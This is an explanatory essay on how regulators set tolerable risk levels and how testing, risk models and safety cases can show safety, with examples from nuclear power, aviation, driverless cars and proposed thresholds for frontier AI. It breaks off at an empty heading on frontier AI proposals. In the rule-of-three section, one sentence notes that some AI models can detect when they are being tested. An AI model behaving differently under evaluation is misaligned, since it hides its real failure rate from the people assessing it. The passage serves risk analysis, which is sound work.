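Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published its first numerical guidelines after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, found that the public had too little information to understand the basis of nuclear safety regulation. According to HSE, he recommended in 1986 that it publish tolerable levels of risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could comment on them.

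HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) extended the approach to other hazards. It divides risks into three bands by a person's chance of dying in a year.

| Band | Workers | The public | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | The activity must change or stop, barring exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | Between the limits | Between the limits | The operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
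| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Inspectors usually ask for nothing more, unless a reasonable improvement is available |

HSE set the lower boundary by comparing it with everyday risks. A person's chance of dying in a given year, averaged over a lifetime, is about one in a hundred, so an extra risk of one in a million adds little. People already accept about that much risk from electricity. The upper limits reflect international agreements and the activities that are hardest to make safe. HSE concedes that these limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, about one construction worker in 21,000 died at work, far below the limit of one in 1,000. Most British workplaces are therefore in the tolerable band, where the duty to reduce risk matters more than the limits.

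### When a company must buy a safeguard

The phrase "as low as reasonably practicable" takes its meaning mainly from *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal decision on whether it was reasonably practicable for a mine's owners to secure the roof and sides of an underground road. Lord Justice Asquith held that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may omit a safeguard only by showing "a gross disproportion between them", meaning that the risk is insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

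This puts the burden of persuasion on the owner. Under *Edwards*, the owner must buy a safeguard even if it costs slightly more than it is worth and would therefore fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. HSE adds that an individual company's ability to pay is irrelevant, since a poor company's workers deserve the same protection as a rich one's.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant with 25 years of life left and a 1 in 100,000 chance of an explosion each year. The checklist multiplies the amount of each kind of harm by its official value in 2003, the yearly chance of an explosion and the 25 years.

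| Harm | People | Value per person | Expected loss over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | | £9,283 |

Because the explosion would be so severe, HSE suggests that the cost might have to reach about ten times the benefit before it is grossly disproportionate. The company might therefore have to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate the risk. It could refuse to buy a £200,000 valve that would do this. It would have to buy a £50,000 valve, even though that is more than five times the expected loss, unless it could justify using a much smaller factor than ten.

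Uncertainty in the figures also counts against the company. The inputs can be wrong by a factor of three or more, so a cost only slightly above the limit is weak grounds for refusing a safety measure. A calculation also cannot justify a risk in the unacceptable band or excuse a company from following established good practice. Inspectors usually compare a workplace with good practice and need no calculation. If a new technology has no established practice, its developer has to do the calculation when the figures are least reliable.

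### Many deaths at once, and risks people choose

A site can meet the limits on individual risk and still be too likely to have an accident that kills many people. Suppose a chemical works has 10,000 neighbours and is expected to have an accident that kills 50 of them once in 2,000 years. Each neighbour's yearly risk of being killed is one in 400,000, well within the tolerable band. HSE would still regard the risk as intolerable, because under its separate limit for a single industrial site, an accident that kills 50 or more people should happen no more than once in 5,000 years.

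HSE based that limit on a decision about Canvey Island, on the Thames, where officials had studied the danger that industrial installations posed to nearby residents. After improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk there just tolerable. HSE warns that the figure may not suit other hazards, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

HSE explains the stricter treatment by saying that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each. A large accident can also destroy public trust in the regulator and the whole industry. In 1980, the NRC's advisers proposed raising the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2, so that an accident killing 100 people would count as about 250 deaths. The case against such weighting is that the victims of separate accidents matter just as much. Money spent on preventing one large accident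 could leave more people to die in small ones. HSE itself has hesitated to impose the cost. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* states that HSE's policy was not to enforce reductions in risk where the only concern was the number of people who might die together.

Limits are looser for risks that people choose. HSE tolerates ten times as much risk for a worker as for a member of the public who has the risk imposed on them. A skier enjoys the sport, can weigh that enjoyment against the danger, and can stop. Someone who lives near a chemical works may get no benefit from it and may be unable to move. Workers fall in between because they are paid but may have few other jobs to choose from.

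The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr estimated in 1969 that people accept voluntary risks about a thousand times greater than involuntary ones with similar benefits. His estimate assumes that people knew how dangerous their chosen activities were. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI safety frameworks have not adequately answered Starr's question, "How safe is safe enough?"

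### Proposed limits for AI

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, has no agreed numerical limit on acceptable risk. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable unless the companies took measures to reduce them. They could define these thresholds by what a model can do instead of by how much risk it poses.

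*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes risk thresholds from capability thresholds. A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm. For example, it might bar a model from raising the chance of a cyberattack that causes a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. A capability threshold describes an ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and requires extra safeguards once a model has it. Capabilities are easier to test than risks, but a capability threshold alone does not show whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

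Koessler and colleagues suggest using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. For example, a regulator might accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a model's help will lead to an epidemic. If ten groups a year try to obtain a dangerous pathogen, and one in a hundred of those who obtain it would start an epidemic, then a model that raises each group's chance of obtaining it by x adds a yearly risk of about 10 × x × 0.01. So x can be at most 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points. The company would then look for the test results at which a model probably gives that much help, and require safeguards from that point. If a hundred groups try, the permitted increase falls to 0.01 percentage points.

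The company may have little idea how many groups will try. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now and use risk thresholds to inform decisions but not to determine them. They consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the limits.

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) proposes putting the full burden of proof on developers. Regulators would set a risk limit for each kind of danger, and developers would have to show that they meet it before developing or deploying a high-risk system. The paper's illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons and for a widespread loss of control over AI, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that threatens democratic institutions, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock.

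The aviation limit applies to an hour of flight and the nuclear limit to a year of a reactor's operation, but the AI limits have no stated unit and could apply to a year, a model or a company. If each new model may carry a 1 in 100,000 risk and companies release 50 models a year, the total risk could reach 1 in 2,000 a year.

The older limits also give very different results for a danger that could kill everyone. A yearly extinction risk of 1 in 100,000 gives each person a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying from it, which HSE's individual limits would class as tolerable. But if HSE's limit for large accidents, one in 5,000 a year for 50 deaths, shrank in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for 8 billion deaths would be one in 800 billion. HSE never meant its limit to be used for so many deaths, and nobody could show that a technology met the scaled limit.

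*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that an existential catastrophe appears infinitely severe in a standard risk assessment, and suggests that the "as low as reasonably practicable" principle eases the problem. The principle allows an activity to go ahead with some risk remaining, but if the loss really is infinite, no safeguard that lowers its probability can cost too much. If the loss is instead counted as 8 billion deaths, removing a 1 in 100,000 chance of it is worth about £107 billion at HSE's 2003 value for preventing a death, before any multiplication by ten. The company would also need to know how much each safeguard reduced the risk.

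More recent work shows that AI companies had barely adopted such limits. Campos and colleagues, in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), argue that AI should eventually have a limit on the probability of harm multiplied by its severity, but they found no developer that explicitly set one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company 0 per cent on whether it stated its risk tolerance at least partly in numbers. The company's framework referred only to capabilities that "could cause severe public safety risks". The European Union's code of practice for AI asks companies to write their own criteria for acceptable risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026) still found most thresholds qualitative or based on capabilities, and called "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon too vague to enforce consistently.

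*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists setting acceptance criteria as an unsolved problem. Developers often consider "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. This can be a sensible measure of one release, but if every company compares its model with the last one released, the total risk can grow in small steps. The metal-on-metal hip implant reached patients through a similar chain of comparisons.

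### False precision and unstated limits

A limit of 1 in 100,000 can look absurd when nobody can estimate the risk to within a factor of a hundred. Koessler and colleagues also warn that risk thresholds give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. In the epidemic example, a company that estimated the risk at twice the limit could meet the limit by assuming that five groups would try instead of ten.

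Experience with aircraft and reactors partly supports this objection. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that engineers in both industries first design for specified accidents, then use probabilities to assess the wider range of risks. It adds that AI systems lack parts that engineers can evaluate independently, as they can a pump or a valve. The NRC also left sabotage out of its draft goals in 1983 because it had no basis for measuring the risk, and deliberate misuse is one of the main dangers people want AI limits to cover.

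Anyone who releases a model accepts some level of risk, whether or not they state it. A limit stated in advance is harder to relax after the test results arrive, when the company has already spent its money and wants to sell. Stating the limit also lets people outside the company object that it is too high, which was Layfield's reason for wanting published figures. Where experts disagree about probabilities, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests using subjective ones, which at least show where they disagree.

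This reply is a convincing defence of the limit, but not of the estimate of a model's risk. A government can decide that people should face no more than a 1 in 100,000 risk without knowing anything about a particular model, just as the NRC chose 0.1 per cent without inspecting a particular reactor. But a company claims false precision when it gives a single figure as proof that its model meets the limit.

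If competent estimates of a model's risk range from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, a limit of 1 in 100,000 cannot settle whether the model may be sold. A law that copied its risk limit from aviation would still have to specify who bears the burden of persuasion.

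## What testing and risk models can show before there is a track record

The most obvious evidence for whoever bears the burden of persuasion is a long series of tests without a failure. Such a series shows less about rare failures than most people expect.

### The rule of three

Suppose a product has the same small probability p of failing each time someone uses it. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually treat a failure rate as ruled out if it would produce such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate not ruled out therefore satisfies

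(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a product goes through a number of trials without a failure, the rule of three puts the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate at about three divided by that number. After 300 such trials, the bound is about 1 in 100. The true rate may be far lower, since a perfect product would have the same record, but 300 trials are too few to establish that.

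Confirming that a design meets the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 342 years to fly that many hours.

The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot that answers 10,000 test questions without giving dangerous advice. The upper bound on its rate of dangerous answers is 3 in 10,000. If people use the chatbot a billion times a day, that test record is compatible with as many as 300,000 dangerous answers a day. To bring the bound down to one a day, the developer would need three billion tests without a dangerous answer.

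The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Testers may not think of the questions that users will ask, and some AI models can detect when someone is testing them. In either case the real failure rate could be above 3/n, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal it. If testers choose harder questions than users do, passing every test is stronger evidence of safety than the rule implies, but estimating how much stronger requires knowing how the two sets of questions differ.

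### Why testing cannot certify the most reliable software

Aircraft engineers faced the problem of showing safety without a track record when computers began to take over flight controls. Unlike a pump, which wears out, software fails because of design mistakes that are there from the start but cause trouble only with particular inputs. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it failed, so engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait about 114 years to see one failure.

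Butler and Finelli of NASA examined two ways round this. The first is to extrapolate from how a program's failure rate falls as bugs are repaired. In one experiment, the rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 repairs. But each remaining bug would appear more rarely than the last, so finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

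Littlewood and Strigini (1993) found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Nearly twelve times as much testing lengthened the average time between failures less than fourfold, because testers first find the faults that cause the most frequent failures. A repair can also introduce a worse fault than the one it fixes, and the only direct evidence that it hasn't is another long period without failures.

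The second way is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and take a majority vote of their answers. Suppose each of three versions gives a wrong answer once in a million runs, the computer runs them every second, and the system fails when at least two are wrong together. Butler and Finelli calculate that if the errors are independent, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. Without that assumption, the chance of failure in any hour could be as high as about 1 in 100. The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had tested the assumption by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Littlewood and Strigini say one reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so separate teams make mistakes on the same ones.

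Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that someone who knows only that a program has run for 1,000 failure-free hours should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000. Greater confidence has to come from other knowledge, such as how well the developer's methods have worked before, but that knowledge is rarely enough. If a method has succeeded in all ten of its previous uses and nothing else is known about it, the estimated chance that it will succeed again is 11/12, or about 92 per cent. A mathematical proof can provide much stronger assurance, but only that the program matches a formal description, which may leave out something that happens in flight.

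If regulators accepted only test results, they would have to keep this software out of aircraft. Aviation authorities instead required good development practice and set no numerical failure rate for the software itself. Airliners with computerised controls have since flown hundreds of millions of hours, and software has caused few of their accidents, so good practice can evidently produce reliability that nobody could have demonstrated beforehand. British nuclear guidance was more cautious. Assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed a lower risk had to have other safeguards. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that a 2010 international safety standard recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way.

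### Driverless cars

Testing can reveal more about cars because they crash often enough. In 2013 Americans drove about 92 million miles for each road death. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, used the rule of three to calculate that a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that its fatality rate was no higher than this. A hundred cars driving non-stop at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

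A single death during the trial would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The distance also depends on how much safer the cars are, since a large improvement takes far fewer miles to prove than a small one. Kalra and Paddock found that a company would need 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that a fleet with 20 per cent fewer deaths was safer than human drivers. For a fleet with 80 per cent fewer deaths, an exact calculation gives roughly 580 million miles.

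The driverless taxi company Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This is close to the 275-million-mile threshold, which applies only to miles without a death. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes, because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. Injuries are more common, and the evidence on them is much stronger. The table gives approximate numbers of crashes, calculated from the company's published rates.

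| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |

The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on ordinary streets in the same areas. Waymo weights the human crash rate toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for all injury crashes, because an estimated 32 per cent of them are missing from police records. The group includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so the figures show an improvement over present traffic, not over a sober and attentive driver. The figures exclude freeways and come from cities with little snow. They also combine many versions of the software, so miles driven by earlier versions could hide a fault in the latest one.

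The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, reached a similar conclusion in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers read crash descriptions and counted the crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, according to Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication. This was 68 per cent fewer per mile than human drivers had over 222 billion miles in the same places.

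Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 76 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco, but a slightly higher crash rate in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo itself reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco over a longer period, so whether the cars are "safer" depends on the choice of crashes to count.

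The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out two gaps in the IIHS study. The study left out freeways, where 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. Driverless cars also often travel empty, so fewer people can be hurt. Waymo replies to the second point that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that airbag deployments, which do not depend on passengers, fell by a similar proportion. This is a good reply for Waymo's figures, but IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for other companies because it had no mileage data for them.

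Nearly all this evidence came after Waymo had put the cars on public roads without drivers. Until a fleet has driven enough miles to have a track record, a company has to rely on indirect evidence. In one study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in the place of each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. The study shows that the software can avoid deaths that human drivers cause, but it cannot reveal kinds of crash that only a computer would cause, because it reconstructed only crashes that human drivers had.

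### Event trees and fault trees

Engineers who cannot test a whole system for long enough can test its parts and calculate how failures of those parts could combine. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches forward according to whether each safeguard works. A fault tree starts with the accident and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

Suppose a hospital loses mains electricity once a year and has two backup generators, each of which fails to start once in 100 attempts. The event tree has three outcomes:

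- the first generator starts, and the hospital has power (99 per cent);
- the first fails and the second starts, and the hospital has power (0.99 per cent);
- both fail, and the hospital goes dark (0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 per cent).

The hospital should therefore lose all power once in 10,000 years. The engineers would need about 30,000 clean tests of the two generators together to confirm that figure directly, by the rule of three. Three hundred clean starts would show that one generator fails no more than once in 100 attempts. Using the tree makes the testing practical, but it requires assuming that the generators fail independently.

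Now suppose the generators share a fuel tank, and one in ten of each generator's failures happens because the fuel is dirty, which stops both. The chance that dirty fuel stops both is 0.001, and each generator has a further 0.009 chance of failing by itself. The chance that both fail is about 0.001 + 0.009², or 0.00108, so the hospital loses all power about once in 925 years.

| Generators | Hospital goes dark if failures are independent | Hospital goes dark if they share a fuel tank |
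|---|---|---|
| One | Once in 100 years | Once in 100 years |
| Two | Once in 10,000 years | Once in about 925 years |
| Three | Once in a million years | Once in about 1,000 years |

With a shared tank, the third generator adds almost no protection, and the hospital would do better to buy a second tank. But an engineer who tests one generator at a time will find a failure rate of 1 in 100 whether or not the generators share a tank, and will notice the danger only by thinking to check the fuel supply. Littlewood and Strigini list missing branches among the assumptions that can undermine such a model, since a tree contains only the failures its makers thought of.

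### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1975 America's water-cooled power reactors had run for only a combined few hundred reactor-years. Even 300 reactor-years without a meltdown would have shown only that the yearly rate per reactor was below 1 in 100. The US government therefore asked a team led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the risk with event trees and fault trees. Their Reactor Safety Study examined two plants in detail and estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its summary compared the danger to the public from 100 reactors with that from meteorites.

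Critics attacked the figures and the comparison, and the NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The Lewis group reported in 1978 that the method was sound and a clear advance on earlier practice. It could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but it concluded that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. Data on some components were poor, and the study's team had trouble accounting for failures with a shared cause and for what operators would do in an emergency. The group also found that the summary described the study poorly. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it did not regard the overall risk estimate as reliable.

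Two months later a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the core melted. The Reactor Safety Study had not examined that plant, but it had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks regulators had concentrated on. A risk model can rank dangers correctly even when its estimate of the total risk is unreliable.

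Operating experience since then has partly tested the total. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so a rate of 1 in 20,000 predicts about one meltdown. There have been three major accidents: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986, and Fukushima in 2011, where the cores of three reactors melted. If the predicted rate were right, three or more accidents would happen by chance about 8 per cent of the time. The estimate was therefore probably too low for the world as a whole, though Chernobyl had a very different design from the plants in the study. Counting smaller accidents, in which some fuel melted at early plants, would make the estimate look worse. The United States alone has had one meltdown in more than 4,500 reactor-years. The predicted rate gives about a 20 per cent chance of at least one, so half a century of operation has not shown whether the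 estimate was right for American reactors.

A single tsunami flooded the backup generators and electrical equipment of several reactors at Fukushima, much as dirty fuel would stop every generator in the hospital. The three meltdowns there should therefore not count as independent failures.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A risk assessment can also fail because of an assumption about people. Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so if that sensor failed, the software could repeatedly push the nose down in normal flight.

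Boeing did not classify this failure as catastrophic in normal flight, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within about four seconds. The classification mattered because the rules do not allow a single fault to cause a catastrophic failure. Suppose a sensor fails once in 100,000 flight hours and one crew in ten does not recover. There would then be one crash every million hours, 1,000 times the permitted rate.

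In simulator tests of the 737 MAX, Boeing made the nose move down unexpectedly to see how pilots responded. But US accident investigators found in 2019 that it had not simulated the sensor failure that would cause this, along with a shaking control column and several misleading warnings at once. In a 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond, a sign that the company's assumption about how quickly pilots would react was wrong. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines one in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

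American law required Boeing to show the FAA that the aircraft was safe, but the FAA had delegated much of the review to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. Boeing therefore did much of the work of deciding whether it had met its own burden of proof. There are good reasons to delegate, since a manufacturer's engineers know the design best and the regulator could not hire enough people to repeat their work. But during development Boeing gave the software about four times as much power to move the tail, and important FAA officials did not know. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had understood too little about the software to assess it independently.

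### Releasing a product in stages

When tests and models can't show in advance whether a product is safe enough, a developer can release it to a few users first and expand only if nothing goes wrong. Kalra and Paddock recommend such pilot studies for driverless cars, with scheduled reviews at which regulators change the rules based on the results. Staged release provides evidence from real use while limiting how many people a fault can hurt. Releasing a useful product early can also save lives. Waymo cites a RAND model in which deploying driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting until they are much safer.

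The chance of a first failure during a stage of deployment depends on how much that stage adds to previous use. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, if all we know is that a product has worked without failure so far, it has a 50 per cent chance of failing during a stage that doubles its total use. If the stage is ten times as large as all previous use, the chance is 91 per cent. To keep it at 1 per cent, the stage must add only about 1 per cent to previous use. Most companies expand much faster, so they depend on the first failure being small enough to survive and repair.

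Monitoring also depends on someone acting on the warning. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that the 737 MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the problem wasn't fixed. The agency reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The Ethiopian Airlines crash happened less than five months after the Lion Air crash.

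Small failures can warn of large ones if both have the same cause. In 1977, 18 months before the meltdown at Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also cut back the cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve in time. The lesson was available before the meltdown, but it did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

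Some dangers may give no such warning. A fault in software that updates every car overnight could appear across the whole fleet at once, and a product that slowly causes cancer could pass through every stage before anyone fell ill. If the first failure could kill millions of people, then after a million uses without a failure, the upper bound on the chance of disaster at each use is still 3 in a million. More uses without a failure would lower that bound, but each one means taking the same risk again.

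## Safety cases: written arguments that a system is safe

A developer whose product lacks a track record can use other evidence to make a safety case. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Regulators ask for one mainly where fixed rules do not fit. An inspector can easily check whether a boiler has the required valve. But for a new kind of machine, nobody may know what to require, so the developer has to identify the dangers and explain how the design deals with them.

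*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four components of a safety case: objectives that the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. A safety case must explain why test results show that the system is safe enough, so test reports alone are not sufficient. Reviewers should presume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them.

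A safety case can meet a burden of persuasion only if someone other than its author can refuse permission. A company that writes and judges its own safety case, and may deploy the system whatever it concludes, has met at most a burden of production.

### A robot in a hospital corridor

Suppose a company wants to run a robot that delivers meals in a hospital. The company's top-level claim is that the robot will seriously injure someone in at most one in a million encounters with people in this hospital's corridors. Three sub-claims support it.

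| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner misses at most 1 person in 1,000 | 3,000 trials without a miss | The people in the trials resemble the people in the corridors |
| When the scanner detects someone, the robot stops in time | It stops within 0.4 metres and can see 3 metres ahead | The floor is dry and the robot keeps to its speed limit |
| When the scanner misses someone, the bumper fails to prevent serious injury at most once in 1,000 collisions | 3,000 test collisions with a dummy, without a failure | The bumper does not fail for the same reasons as the scanner |

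The evidence supports both figures of 1 in 1,000 by the rule of three. The robot can injure someone only if the scanner and the bumper both fail, and 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 is one in a million.

The weakest part of the safety case is its assumption that people will be upright. The scanner and the bumper are both 35 centimetres above the floor, and everyone in the trials was upright, and so was the dummy. A patient who has fallen would lie below both devices. If one encounter in 100,000 is with someone on the floor, the robot could seriously injure people in about 11 encounters per million, which is 11 times the limit.

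The test results are still correct, but they do not cover a patient on the floor. The company could lower the scanner and bumper and repeat the tests with a dummy on the floor. It could also restrict the conditions in which the robot is used, for example by having a porter walk beside it.

### From nuclear licensing to Piper Alpha

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. The practice later spread to oil, chemicals and transport. Buhl and colleagues explain that a series of accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s made people doubt the older approach, in which companies followed detailed design rules. A company could follow every rule without examining the dangers of its own plant.

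On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded, and neighbouring platforms kept sending oil and gas into the connected pipelines while Piper Alpha burned. The disaster killed 167 people, according to HSE.

Until then, inspectors had enforced one rigid set of rules on every platform in the British North Sea, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991). Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, made 106 recommendations. The government told Parliament in November 1990 that the main one was for operators to comprehensively assess the safety of their own installations (Hansard, 1990). They would submit these assessments as safety cases, which the regulator would keep under review. The new regulations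 took effect in May 1993 and required each operator to identify the hazards on its platform, show how it would control them, and get the authorities' approval.

About a decade later Cullen led another inquiry, into a train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London that killed 31 people in 1999. By then railway companies were also writing safety cases. Witnesses complained that the companies hired consultants to write them, so their own staff learned little from them. They also said that auditors checked paperwork instead of what happened in practice, and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

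### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a pipe heated to about 400 degrees, in a part of the fuselage with no automatic fire suppression. The danger came from design decisions in the 1960s and later modifications. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had not alarmed anyone.

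A safety case completed the year before had concluded that the aircraft was safe. The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the work to the original manufacturers. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the review, described what went wrong in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). He said the safety case left 40 per cent of the risks unresolved, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Crews and engineers at the Nimrods' base took no part in the work, and very few knew the document existed. Officials approved it during a slide presentation.

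Haddon-Cave's main explanation was that the people involved already believed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. By the rule of three, 30 years without such a fire would be compatible with an almost one in ten chance each year of a fire somewhere in the fleet. The early years were also poor evidence about 2006, when the aircraft were older and flying more demanding missions.

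Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports the review's conclusion that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. This conclusion blames the people who prepared the case rather than the method, but Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. They were too long, gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and tended to become "self-fulfilling prophesies" because the people writing them set out to show that the equipment was safe.

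In the *Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable, but he proposed renaming them "risk cases", making them much shorter and having front-line crews help to write them. Britain's Ministry of Defence accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, although *Clear, Compelling Arguments* reports that the ministry has since rejected risk cases.

### Leveson's criticism

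The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that the form of a safety case makes such mistakes more likely. People who have to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and tend to discount evidence that it isn't, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Leveson wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe. An engineer asked to prove that the hospital robot can detect people might test it on colleagues in the corridor, while one asked how the robot could run someone over is more likely to think of a patient on the floor.

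Leveson also objected that hardly anyone had tested whether safety cases prevent accidents. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is still little empirical evidence that they do, though most practitioners consider them effective. That opinion is weak evidence, since the people who approved the Nimrod's safety case presumably trusted it too.

Better evidence is hard to get because major accidents are rare and governments usually make several changes at once. Cullen's recommendations also covered equipment, evacuation and the workforce's role in safety, so a fall in offshore deaths would not show that safety cases caused it. The lack of evidence is a good reason not to rely on a safety case alone, but it does not show that fixed rules would work better, particularly for a technology that has no established rules.

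### Three replies

Defenders of safety cases have responded to the charge of confirmation bias by changing how people write and review them. One change is independent challenge, in which people who did not write the case try to refute it. Haddon-Cave cites the software engineer Tim Kelly, who warned that organisations often have people who can build a safety case but lack people who can criticise one. Independent reviewers also need access to the system, because someone who saw only the robot's test results would not know the height of its scanner.

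A safety case can also include counter-evidence. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed a method called Assurance 2.0, in which authors and reviewers search for "defeaters", or reasons to doubt a claim or the argument for it. The authors must then answer each defeater, change the system, or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. Reviewers can also build a counter-case, a full argument that the system is not safe enough.

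Assurance 2.0 also assesses how strongly each piece of evidence supports a claim by comparing how likely that evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. The robot would have passed 3,000 trials with upright people whether or not it could detect someone on the floor, so those trials don't support the claim that it can.

The third change is to state how confident the authors are. Suppose a safety case depends on ten sub-claims, all of which must be true, and its authors are 99 per cent sure of each. Their confidence in the top-level claim could be as low as 90 per cent. Writing this down prevents readers from being more certain of the top-level claim than the sub-claims justify. But the authors' bias can affect the figures, so they are useful mainly when an independent reviewer can question them.

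### Proposals for frontier AI

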